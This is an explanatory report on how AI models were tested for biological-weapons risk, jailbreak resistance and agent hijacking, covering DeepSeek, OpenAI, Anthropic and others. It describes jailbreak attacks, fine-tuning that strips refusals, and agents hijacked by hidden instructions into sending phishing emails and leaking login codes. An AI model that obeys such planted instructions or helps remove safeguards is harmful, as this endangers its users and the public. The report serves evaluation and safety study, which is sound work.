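TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) appeared three days after the podcast. It quoted both "the worst" and "no blocks whatsoever" and left out the sentence in which Amodei doubted that current models were dangerous. It also reported that DeepSeek had "produced concerning bioweapons-related data" during the test. Amodei came close to implying that, but he reported only an absence of refusals.

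Muchai, in the crypto news site Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was 'the worst'*, attributed the result to R1, which Amodei had not named, and thought the result would probably make consumers reconsider using the chatbot. The story kept part of the caveat, in a clause about danger "in the near future", but it also carried Cisco's chart of attack success rates under a headline about bioweapons.

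Cisco's 100% for R1 is easy to mistake for Anthropic's result, as at least one forum commenter did until another reader pointed out that the tests were separate. The mistake makes the chief executive's claim look better supported than it was. Cisco's figures averaged results across six groups of harm, and on the chemical and biological prompts alone, R1 tied with Llama and GPT-4o. Anthropic seems to have asked its questions directly, without a jailbreak, and models that all fail under jailbreaks can still respond differently to direct questions.

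The Decoder covered the March submission alongside OpenAI's, which called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", under a headline about both companies raising the alarm. In May, Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, used the name as shorthand in Lawfare, asking what would happen when there was a widely available "DeepSeek for bioweapons". The phrase implies that DeepSeek was not already such a model, and Adler wrote that testers had found earlier leading models too weak to cause extreme harm.

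### Motives and replies

Several WeChat accounts translated Amodei's interview in full, and ChinaTalk collected Chinese readers' reactions. One account agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another accused him of double standards for calling DeepSeek's model unsafe while inviting Chinese researchers to work in America. A Weibo user reported that many people on X, already tired of Claude's refusals, thought he had accidentally advertised DeepSeek. None of the reactions ChinaTalk quoted disputed the test result.

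Suspicion of Amodei's motives is reasonable. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and in the same interview he called for a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip. He also said that Anthropic had released a defense against jailbreaks that day, so the contrast with a rival that had no blocks was useful to the company.

However, his case for export controls did not rest on the bioweapons test. He told Schneider that he would have argued almost the same if DeepSeek had offered its model only as a hosted service, because he was concerned about a strong Chinese model and thought people made too much of open weights. He also said the models weren't dangerous yet, which someone who mainly wanted to frighten policymakers would be unlikely to add. The link with policy was closer in Clark's September answers, which followed the refusal counts directly with a call for Congress to keep DeepSeek from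 the infrastructure it would need to overtake American companies.

Anthropic also ran this kind of test on its own models. In the same month as the podcast, according to a TIME investigation that Hvylya summarizes, a controlled trial indicated that an unreleased Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Anthropic's testers could not decide whether it was safe, and the company held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 10 days. In March, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said his company's models were approaching the point where they could let an unskilled person do what now takes something like a PhD in virology. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) argues that these tests have limits as evidence of real danger. Those limits apply to Claude's results as much as to DeepSeek's.

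This evidence makes it credible that R1 seldom refused, particularly since DeepSeek's own tests also suggest this. It gives little support to the claim that DeepSeek was the worst, which depends on a list of models that Anthropic has not published.

DeepSeek does not appear to have answered Amodei. The closest it came was the safety statement in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* report, which doesn't mention him. DeepSeek rates the model's inherent safety as "moderate", about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior when its own risk control system is running. The comparison is generous, because GPT-4o gave safe responses to twice as many HarmBench prompts in DeepSeek's own results. DeepSeek is franker about capability, conceding that jailbreaks can get dangerous content out of R1, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning makes those plans more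 workable.

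## 2025: ranking models by what they can do once refusals are removed

Amodei ranked DeepSeek by what it failed to refuse. If people can remove a model's refusals, the help it can give them afterwards matters more. In 2025 several groups tried to measure that separately, and the models ranked in a different order than they had on the refusal tests.

### Getting past refusals to measure ability

A developer can train a helpful-only version of its model by rewarding it for answering any request. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A short extra stage of reinforcement learning brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% without lowering general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the developer can do this to a closed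 model, so outsiders depend on the developer to share the altered version or its scores.

Outsiders can instead fine-tune a model (train it further on examples they choose) if they have its weights or its provider sells fine-tuning. This can also damage the model's abilities, so a low score afterwards may reflect either a weak model or bad training.

The simplest method is to ask stand-in questions that models rarely refuse, as Bowen and colleagues did in chemistry. It is also the easiest way to compare different companies' models, because any tester can put the same questions to all of them. But it fails once models start refusing the stand-ins too.

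### FAR.AI fine-tunes four models

Three days after Cisco's test, the research organization FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which describes fine-tuning four models on harmful questions and answers. The researchers chose GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro because they were the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. The fourth was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, not R1 itself. The attack combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak, and no provider's checks prevented it.

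They scored the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests in six categories. A language model judges whether each response is a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it is. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request, and Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored over 80% and rarely refused.

Before fine-tuning, all four models scored within about six points of each other on plain requests. The gap that made headlines in early 2025 appeared under jailbreaks. Murphy and colleagues also found it in a separate test of about a dozen jailbreaks, where DeepSeek's R1 was somewhat less robust than the others, although the differences varied a lot between jailbreaks. After fine-tuning, R1 no longer stood out.

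StrongREJECT scores need some care because they measure how useful an answer looks, not whether it is correct. One version of the distilled DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. They instead reported a lower-scoring version, which usually gave detailed answers. In the jailbreak test, a program that rewords requests sometimes produced a nearly harmless one, and the judge still scored the answer highly. Cisco used an attack from the same family but had people check its jailbreaks.

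Fine-tuning made the four models about equally likely to comply with harmful requests, but not necessarily equally dangerous. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, would presumably give less useful help than GPT-4o. Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone deciding whether to release a fine-tunable model should judge it by the most dangerous version that fine-tuning could produce.

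The rule suits open weights, but it is too harsh on hosted models. Murphy and colleagues think a simple output filter would have blocked their attacks on the three closed models, and a provider can add such a filter or stop selling fine-tuning at any time.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, published a set of stand-in questions about laboratory work with viruses. According to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

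In the multiple-choice version, a model sees four to ten statements and must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. The test has 322 questions, so if the models' scores are treated as independent, o3's lead is about 2.7 standard errors over Claude and about 1.6 over Gemini. o3 therefore very probably knows more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its advantage over Gemini is less certain.

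Oddly, specialists got fewer than a quarter of the questions right in their own fields. SecureBio thinks that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, that individual experts often miss that consensus, and that models are good at reproducing it. It also found questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Beating 94% of virologists therefore means matching a panel's advice more often than they did, and does not show skill in the lab. The test also does not measure how hazardous a model is, because it covers standard methods and SecureBio left out the most dangerous material.

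These scores are now out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

By then some models were also refusing the stand-ins. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens of concern, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Counting only the questions they answered, both did better than GPT-5.5. But Opus 4's lead means very little, because the few questions it answered were probably not a random sample. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step biology tasks on which leading models match or exceed experts, also excludes refused attempts from its scores.

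### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They trained one version only to stop refusing. They then trained two others to be as capable as possible, one in biology with a web browser and one in hacking exercises.

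One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, so the score didn't measure what it knew. After fine-tuning, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's rough estimate of expert performance.

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues ran a helpful-only version of o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

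| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Written answers on creating a threat | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

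The fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same score as o3 on four of SecureBio's own knowledge tests, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser.

The hacking results came out differently. Fine-tuning barely helped, o3 did at least as well on every test, and no model got through a simulated network without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing its refusals could not reveal anything. (CAISI scored much newer models on cyber tasks in 2026.)

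OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI uses that label for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, which was one reason it released the weights.

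The comparison favors gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. Where they refused, it used jailbreaks and repeated attempts. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, since the real gap between gpt-oss and models already available is probably smaller than the measured one. But the results are much less useful as a ranking, because a lead of a few points over a DeepSeek model that nobody had fine-tuned can't be used to tell which would be more dangerous if both had the same fine-tuning and tools.

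Wallace and colleagues raise another problem with judging a release by what it adds. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass while capabilities gradually reach a dangerous level.

### Which models change places

The table sets Cisco's test beside the Virology Capabilities Test, company by company.

| Company | Prompts jailbroken by Cisco, January 2025 | Virology score, April 2025 |
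|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 100% (R1) | no figure |
| Google | 64% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 37.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 33.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI | 26% (o1-preview) | 43.8% (o3) |

OpenAI's reasoning models go from the least to the most worrying of the four. DeepSeek goes the other way, because its updated R1 trailed the fine-tuned gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests and scored far below Claude on Anthropic's pathogen evaluations. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3. Google and Anthropic stay in the same order.

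The evidence for the swap is stronger for companies than for models, because only Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in both columns, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are newer than the models Cisco attacked. OpenAI's place in the refusal order also depends on which of its models is used, since Cisco jailbroke GPT-4o on 86% of prompts.

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published a cleaner comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report*, which gives knowledge and refusal scores for 13 open-weight models, including its own model, Beam, on the same tests. Beam came first on SecureBio's human pathogen test with 61%, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 60.7%. Each model answered the 100 questions three times, so Beam's lead was one answer in 300. The weakest of the 13 scored 48.3%, above the 31% that SecureBio had estimated was enough to beat the median expert.

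Refusal rates varied far more. Of 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should decline, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Beam at 52% on the virology questions that need no image, but refused far fewer of the high-risk requests.

Beam is one of the safest open-weight models judged by its refusals, but it narrowly ranks as the most dangerous on pathogen knowledge. These models differ mostly in their refusals, which a user can remove. Reflection AI had an interest in the result, and it counted any refused knowledge question as a wrong answer, so the scores may understate what the more cautious models know.

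### What the scores mean for an amateur

All these tests measure knowledge or planning, and building a working weapon takes much more than that. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. They argued that a model that does badly on the tests probably adds little risk, but that a good score is hard to interpret. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common public tests, but doubted that multiple-choice results could establish how much a model would help an amateur.

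The tests leave out obstacles such as laboratory skill and access to equipment. People mostly learn laboratory skills by doing, and the equipment is expensive and hard to buy without anyone noticing. Ho and Berg also found that results for one company's model on another company's test are rarely available, which makes the models hard to rank. For four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek), they found no published information on whether the company had run biological risk tests. SecureBio has since made comparison easier with a public dashboard that scores nine companies' models in the same way.

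The best evidence on hands-on skill came from a trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The models included o3, which had beaten 94% of virologists on SecureBio's questions. Over eight weeks, participants worked through laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

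This null result is weak because so few people finished in either group that Hong and colleagues put their chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds at about 36%. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI raised success about 1.4-fold (range 0.74 to 2.62). The group with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. It did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference just missed statistical significance.

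AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

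People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this evidence, suggests that they could gain more from AI models because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to act on its tests. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. The tests made such help plausible but did not prove it. Ho and Berg also think the obstacles are somewhat overstated, since virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other difficulties and quite a few people already have access to a laboratory. Given this uncertainty, precaution is reasonable because unnecessary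 safeguards do much less harm than missing ones.

Anthropic could add safeguards to Claude because it controls the model. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Adler (2025) asks what happens when an equally capable model comes from a developer that doesn't or can't add them. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after its September 2024 preview. Adler expected other developers to match Opus 4 just as quickly, and some of them to skip Anthropic's precautions, which no law required. He worried most about a downloadable model, whose safeguards nobody can enforce, from a company outside American jurisdiction.

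Adler concedes that Anthropic may have overestimated Opus 4, that few people want to use a biological weapon, and that materials may be harder to get than knowledge, but he doesn't think anyone should count on this. He proposes mandatory domestic testing and agreements with China and other powers.

Judging by knowledge scores alone, much of what Adler feared had happened by November 2026. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and ten of them refused little. It is less clear whether they can help an amateur. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten of them using Beam and ten using Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. An expert scored 17 of the 20 plans at zero. One participant using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The company concluded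 that neither model gives novices material help, but it had no group working without AI, so it could not measure what the models added.

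## September 2025: the US government compares DeepSeek with American models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI measured both refusals and capabilities, whereas most earlier testers had measured only one. The DeepSeek models did worse than the American ones on both.

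The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, the most capable of the three. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies.

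### What CAISI found

NIST put only a few numbers in its announcement. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals* (2025) and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported more from the full evaluation.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% (reference models) |
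| Hijacking tests in which the agent tried to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Hijacking tests in which the agent sent phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) |
| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | 55% (V3.1) | 63% to 67% |

The DeepSeek column combines results from three models, so the scores don't all belong to one model. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, but it still answered nearly every malicious request. Ticong gives 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models, which presumably refers to the other two.

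The American results cover only two companies. The trade publication MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok. CAISI also left out Google and Meta, whose models had resisted Cisco's attack less well than Anthropic's, so a wider sample of American models could easily have done much worse than 8%.

### One jailbreak

For the jailbreak result, CAISI combined its malicious requests with what NIST calls "a common jailbreaking technique". According to Ticong, the jailbreak prompts were public. NIST's announcement omits the number of requests, the reason for choosing that technique, and who or what judged the responses.

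The number of requests matters least of these. Suppose CAISI had used only 20 requests, and R1-0528 had answered 19 of them and an American model two. By the same calculation as for Cisco's test, the probability of a result this lopsided between two equally weak models is below one in 10,000, regardless of which requests both models answered.

The choice of jailbreak matters much more, because the test used only one. A model trained against well-known jailbreaks can have a very low rate on this test and still fail against unfamiliar ones. Other testers, including DeepSeek, had already found R1 weak against other attacks, so the 94% is unlikely to be due only to the technique used. The 8% is a less reliable guide to how the American models would withstand a persistent attacker.

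Not knowing who or what judged the responses matters less here than it did for comparisons of models a few points apart. A lax judge alone could not easily produce an 86-point gap, though 94% may still overstate how often R1-0528 gave real help.

### Filters, weights and gpt-oss

Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the companies' programming interfaces. That could be true of gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models, which are open-weight, but it is almost certainly false for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, which are available only as hosted services. So DeepSeek's models had only their refusal training to protect against the jailbreak, while filters may also have protected three of the four American models.

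gpt-oss could separate the two effects, because it is American and its downloaded weights come without a filter. NIST published only an average for the American "reference models", but the average limits how badly gpt-oss can have done. If 8% is the plain average of all four models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, and that only if the other three answered none. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% for American models is a range across individual models, the ceiling is 12%.

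Either way, a model without a filter resisted this jailbreak far better than R1-0528 did, which suggests that refusal training explains most of the gap. This assumes that CAISI counted gpt-oss among its reference models, which is likely, though NIST didn't say so explicitly. The result also fits gpt-oss-120b's high refusal rate in Reflection AI's comparison. But resistance to jailbreaks offers little protection against people who alter the weights, as OpenAI's own fine-tuning had shown.

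### DeepSeek's own results, with and without its filter

DeepSeek had published its own figures on how much a filter adds to its models' safety. Earlier that month, *Nature* published its paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The revised *DeepSeek-R1* report describes the safety tests in full. DeepSeek gives its own models' results with and without its filter, while the rivals' results include whatever filters their providers applied.

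The table compares R1 and V3 with the rival models on the same 1,120 questions, in percent. "Rejected" covers refusals by the model and blocks by a filter, and the remaining responses were safe answers.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
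| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

R1 is by far the worst model in the table without the filter, but with it the same weights give fewer unsafe answers under jailbreak than any rival's model, and only V3 with the same filter gives fewer. DeepSeek's 85.9% and CAISI's 94% come from different tests and different versions of R1, but they are close for two testers with opposite interests. Both figures are for the model without a filter, so CAISI's result doesn't show what users of DeepSeek's own app would have encountered.

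Oddly, R1 with the filter gave a smaller share of unsafe answers when DeepSeek added jailbreak texts to the questions (4.3%) than when DeepSeek asked them plainly (8.5%). This is probably because jailbreak texts contain many of the words on the filter's keyword list, which trigger a review. DeepSeek chose the jailbreaks at random, so it didn't test the filter against anyone trying to get around it. One drawback is that the filter raised the share of plain questions rejected from 5.6% to 27.3%.

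DeepSeek found that GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. The questions range from terrorism to marital fidelity, so the overall percentages are weak evidence about weapons. The category closest to weapons is illegal and criminal behavior, which includes terrorism, drugs and cybercrime. DeepSeek wrote that R1 did exceptionally well in this category, which is fair with the filter on, when 6.6% of R1's answers were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest share of the six models.

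DeepSeek also averaged each model's scores on six public benchmarks, four of which it took from an independent evaluator. R1 with the filter scored 95.0, just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6) and o1 (93.6). Without the filter it scored 85.9, the lowest average. R1's two averages differ only because of HarmBench, since DeepSeek used the same scores for the other five benchmarks in both. DeepSeek also translated its own questions into 50 languages. On these, R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.2% for GPT-4o.

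None of these tests measures dangerous capability. DeepSeek advised developers who build on the open weights to add similar controls, as Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) also reported.

Later evidence casts some doubt on whether the official service is as safe as DeepSeek's figures imply. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% to 100% of the time, although the model had blocked every direct request. Anyone with API access could do this, so either the filter doesn't cover the API or it failed. DeepSeek also seems to have become less open about safety. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had run safety tests before releasing V3.2 in December 2025.

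### Hijacked agents

Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in data that an AI agent reads, so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent users' login details to the attacker.

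A ratio of 12 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 6% against 0.5% or 48% against 4%. The individual results in the first table suggest rates closer to the second pair. A rate near 48% would be a serious weakness in a product that reads strangers' emails or web pages.

The test may have been slightly unfair to the original R1. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and that it planned to fix this in the next version. Agents depend on tools, so anyone building one on R1 was using the model for something DeepSeek hadn't prepared it for. This matters less for the later R1-0528 and V3.1.

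The American rates probably make those models look more secure than they are. In earlier work on hijacking, CAISI had concluded that evaluations need to adapt, because testers can still find new weaknesses in a system that resists known attacks. One way to adapt is to hold a competition in which people develop new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that the center later ran with the security company Gray Swan and others.

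Hijacking is also a different danger from the ones Cisco and Amodei had in mind, because it puts the agent's user at risk. A model that is easy to hijack can be a terrible choice for a company's email system without being particularly useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

### Weaker at hacking

The order was reversed on capability, with the American models ahead. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but the gap on cyber tasks was much larger. GPT-5 solved 74% of the Cybench exercises and V3.1 solved 40%, so GPT-5 solved 85% more.

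V3.1 therefore had weaker safeguards than GPT-5 but was also less capable, so which is more dangerous depends on how often GPT-5 can be made to help. By Ticong's ranges, V3.1 answers at least 95% of malicious requests under the common jailbreak and GPT-5 at most 12%. Multiplying these rates by the models' Cybench scores gives 38% to 40% for V3.1 and no more than 9% for GPT-5, which makes V3.1 look much more dangerous. But GPT-5 would match V3.1 if an attack got it to answer a little over half of malicious requests, and it would be nearly twice as capable a helper if both models stopped refusing entirely.

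This rough product has the same weakness as the one in the invented example earlier, because solving practice exercises and answering malicious requests are different tasks. It also doesn't account for the difference in access, since V3.1's weights are open and GPT-5's are not.

### "Dangerous and shortsighted"

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had ordered CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The plan also asked it to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. Congress also applied pressure. In a U.S. Senate letter (2025) of 1 August, lawmakers told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that they were worried about security flaws in DeepSeek's models and about Americans' data. They also cited reports that DeepSeek was helping China's military, an allegation that CAISI's benchmarks don't test.

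When Lutnick announced the results, he thanked Trump for the Action Plan. "American AI dominates," he said, and DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." He wrote on X that DeepSeek "lags far behind, especially in cyber", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

The hijacking results support a narrower warning than his, that building agents on these three models is risky. He warned about foreign AI in general, but CAISI tested only one foreign company's models and had no results for Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Mistral. He also counted DeepSeek's weakness in cyber tasks against it, although a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to hackers. Both parts of his argument make sense if "dangerous" means dangerous for America to depend on, which is a judgment about trade and national security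 as much as about safety.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who generalized in the same way, saying the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk reported that CAISI called its findings preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" in its measurements, and stated that including a model in the report did not imply that it was superior to any other.

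The evaluation was later useful to CAISI. Senator Budd (2026) cited it in a June 2026 letter calling for more of the center's research, and in August Representative Khanna (2026) quoted the Action Plan's order in a letter to the Commerce Department about the center.

### A critic's objections

The fullest criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer of "uncensored" models, which don't refuse requests. His article *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He accepted that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, and attributed this to the company spending less on safety training. That explanation is plausible, because R1's weakness seems to be fixable with more training. Huawei says that DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version it later made with Zhejiang University, blocks nearly all common threats.

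Hartford's best objection was that CAISI had not tested other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He suspected that open models in general have weaker safeguards than closed ones. He overlooked that one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open, although elsewhere in the essay he called it "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He gave no data for that claim, and a model can resist one common jailbreak and still be vulnerable to others. But one open model can't represent the rest, and Llama's near-tie with R1 in Cisco's test suggests that he may well have been right about the others.

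He also accused NIST of blurring together DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, and its downloadable weights, which don't send data anywhere. This is a good point about privacy, and a useful correction for readers who took the report as evidence of spying. It answers the jailbreak and hijacking results less well, because those concern how the model responds, and a copy running on an American server responds the same way unless someone adds a filter.

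Another complaint was that CAISI treated only Chinese bias as a risk. Its test used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. By Ticong's figures, V3.1 did so in 12% of its answers in Chinese and 5% of those in English, against 2% to 3% for American models, so the gap in English is closer to twofold. Questions about China can't reveal an American bias, and neither kind of bias has much to do with the dangers the other tests measured.

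Finally, Hartford objected that outsiders could not check the private benchmarks. The justification for keeping them secret is the same as for Anthropic's tests, but readers must then trust an agency whose parent department had a stake in the answer.

CAISI does not appear to have replied to him. But when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 in May 2026, CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own scores to rule out mistakes. By its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI was reporting capabilities and safeguards separately.

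## January 2026: when attack success rates can be compared

By the end of 2025, testers had published conflicting attack success rates for some of the same models. GPT-4o's rate was 86% in Cisco's test and 30.4% in DeepSeek's. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 takes most of its examples from studies that compared jailbreaks, but rankings of models by success rate face the same problems.

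### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures accurately describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new treatment is better also requires treating the figures as estimates for everyone who might take the treatments, and assuming that three-year survival is the right measure, although side effects and cost matter too. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be invalid, however many patients took part.

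An attack success rate is also an estimate, and what it estimates is a probability defined by a threat model. A threat model has three parts: criteria for what counts as a success, a distribution of the harmful goals that attackers have, and the conditions of the attack, such as what access attackers have and how often they may try. For a single attempt, the probability is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim D}\left[\,s(R, P) = 1\,\right]$$

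where *P* is a request drawn from the distribution of goals *D*, *R* is the model's response under the stated conditions, and *s* is the verdict of a perfect judge. A real test replaces *D* with a list of prompts and *s* with a fallible judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying probabilities would make sense even if the tester knew them exactly. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures its underlying probability. Precision alone is not enough, because a tester could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

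Some lists of prompts fail the validity condition because many of the "harmful" requests are harmless. In a 2024 study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, 31% to 52% of 160 requests succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. One of the requests asked for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy of the time. One clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Chu's group had reported success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that OpenAI's ban was failing. On a list like this, a model that answers reasonable questions ranks as less safe than one that refuses them.

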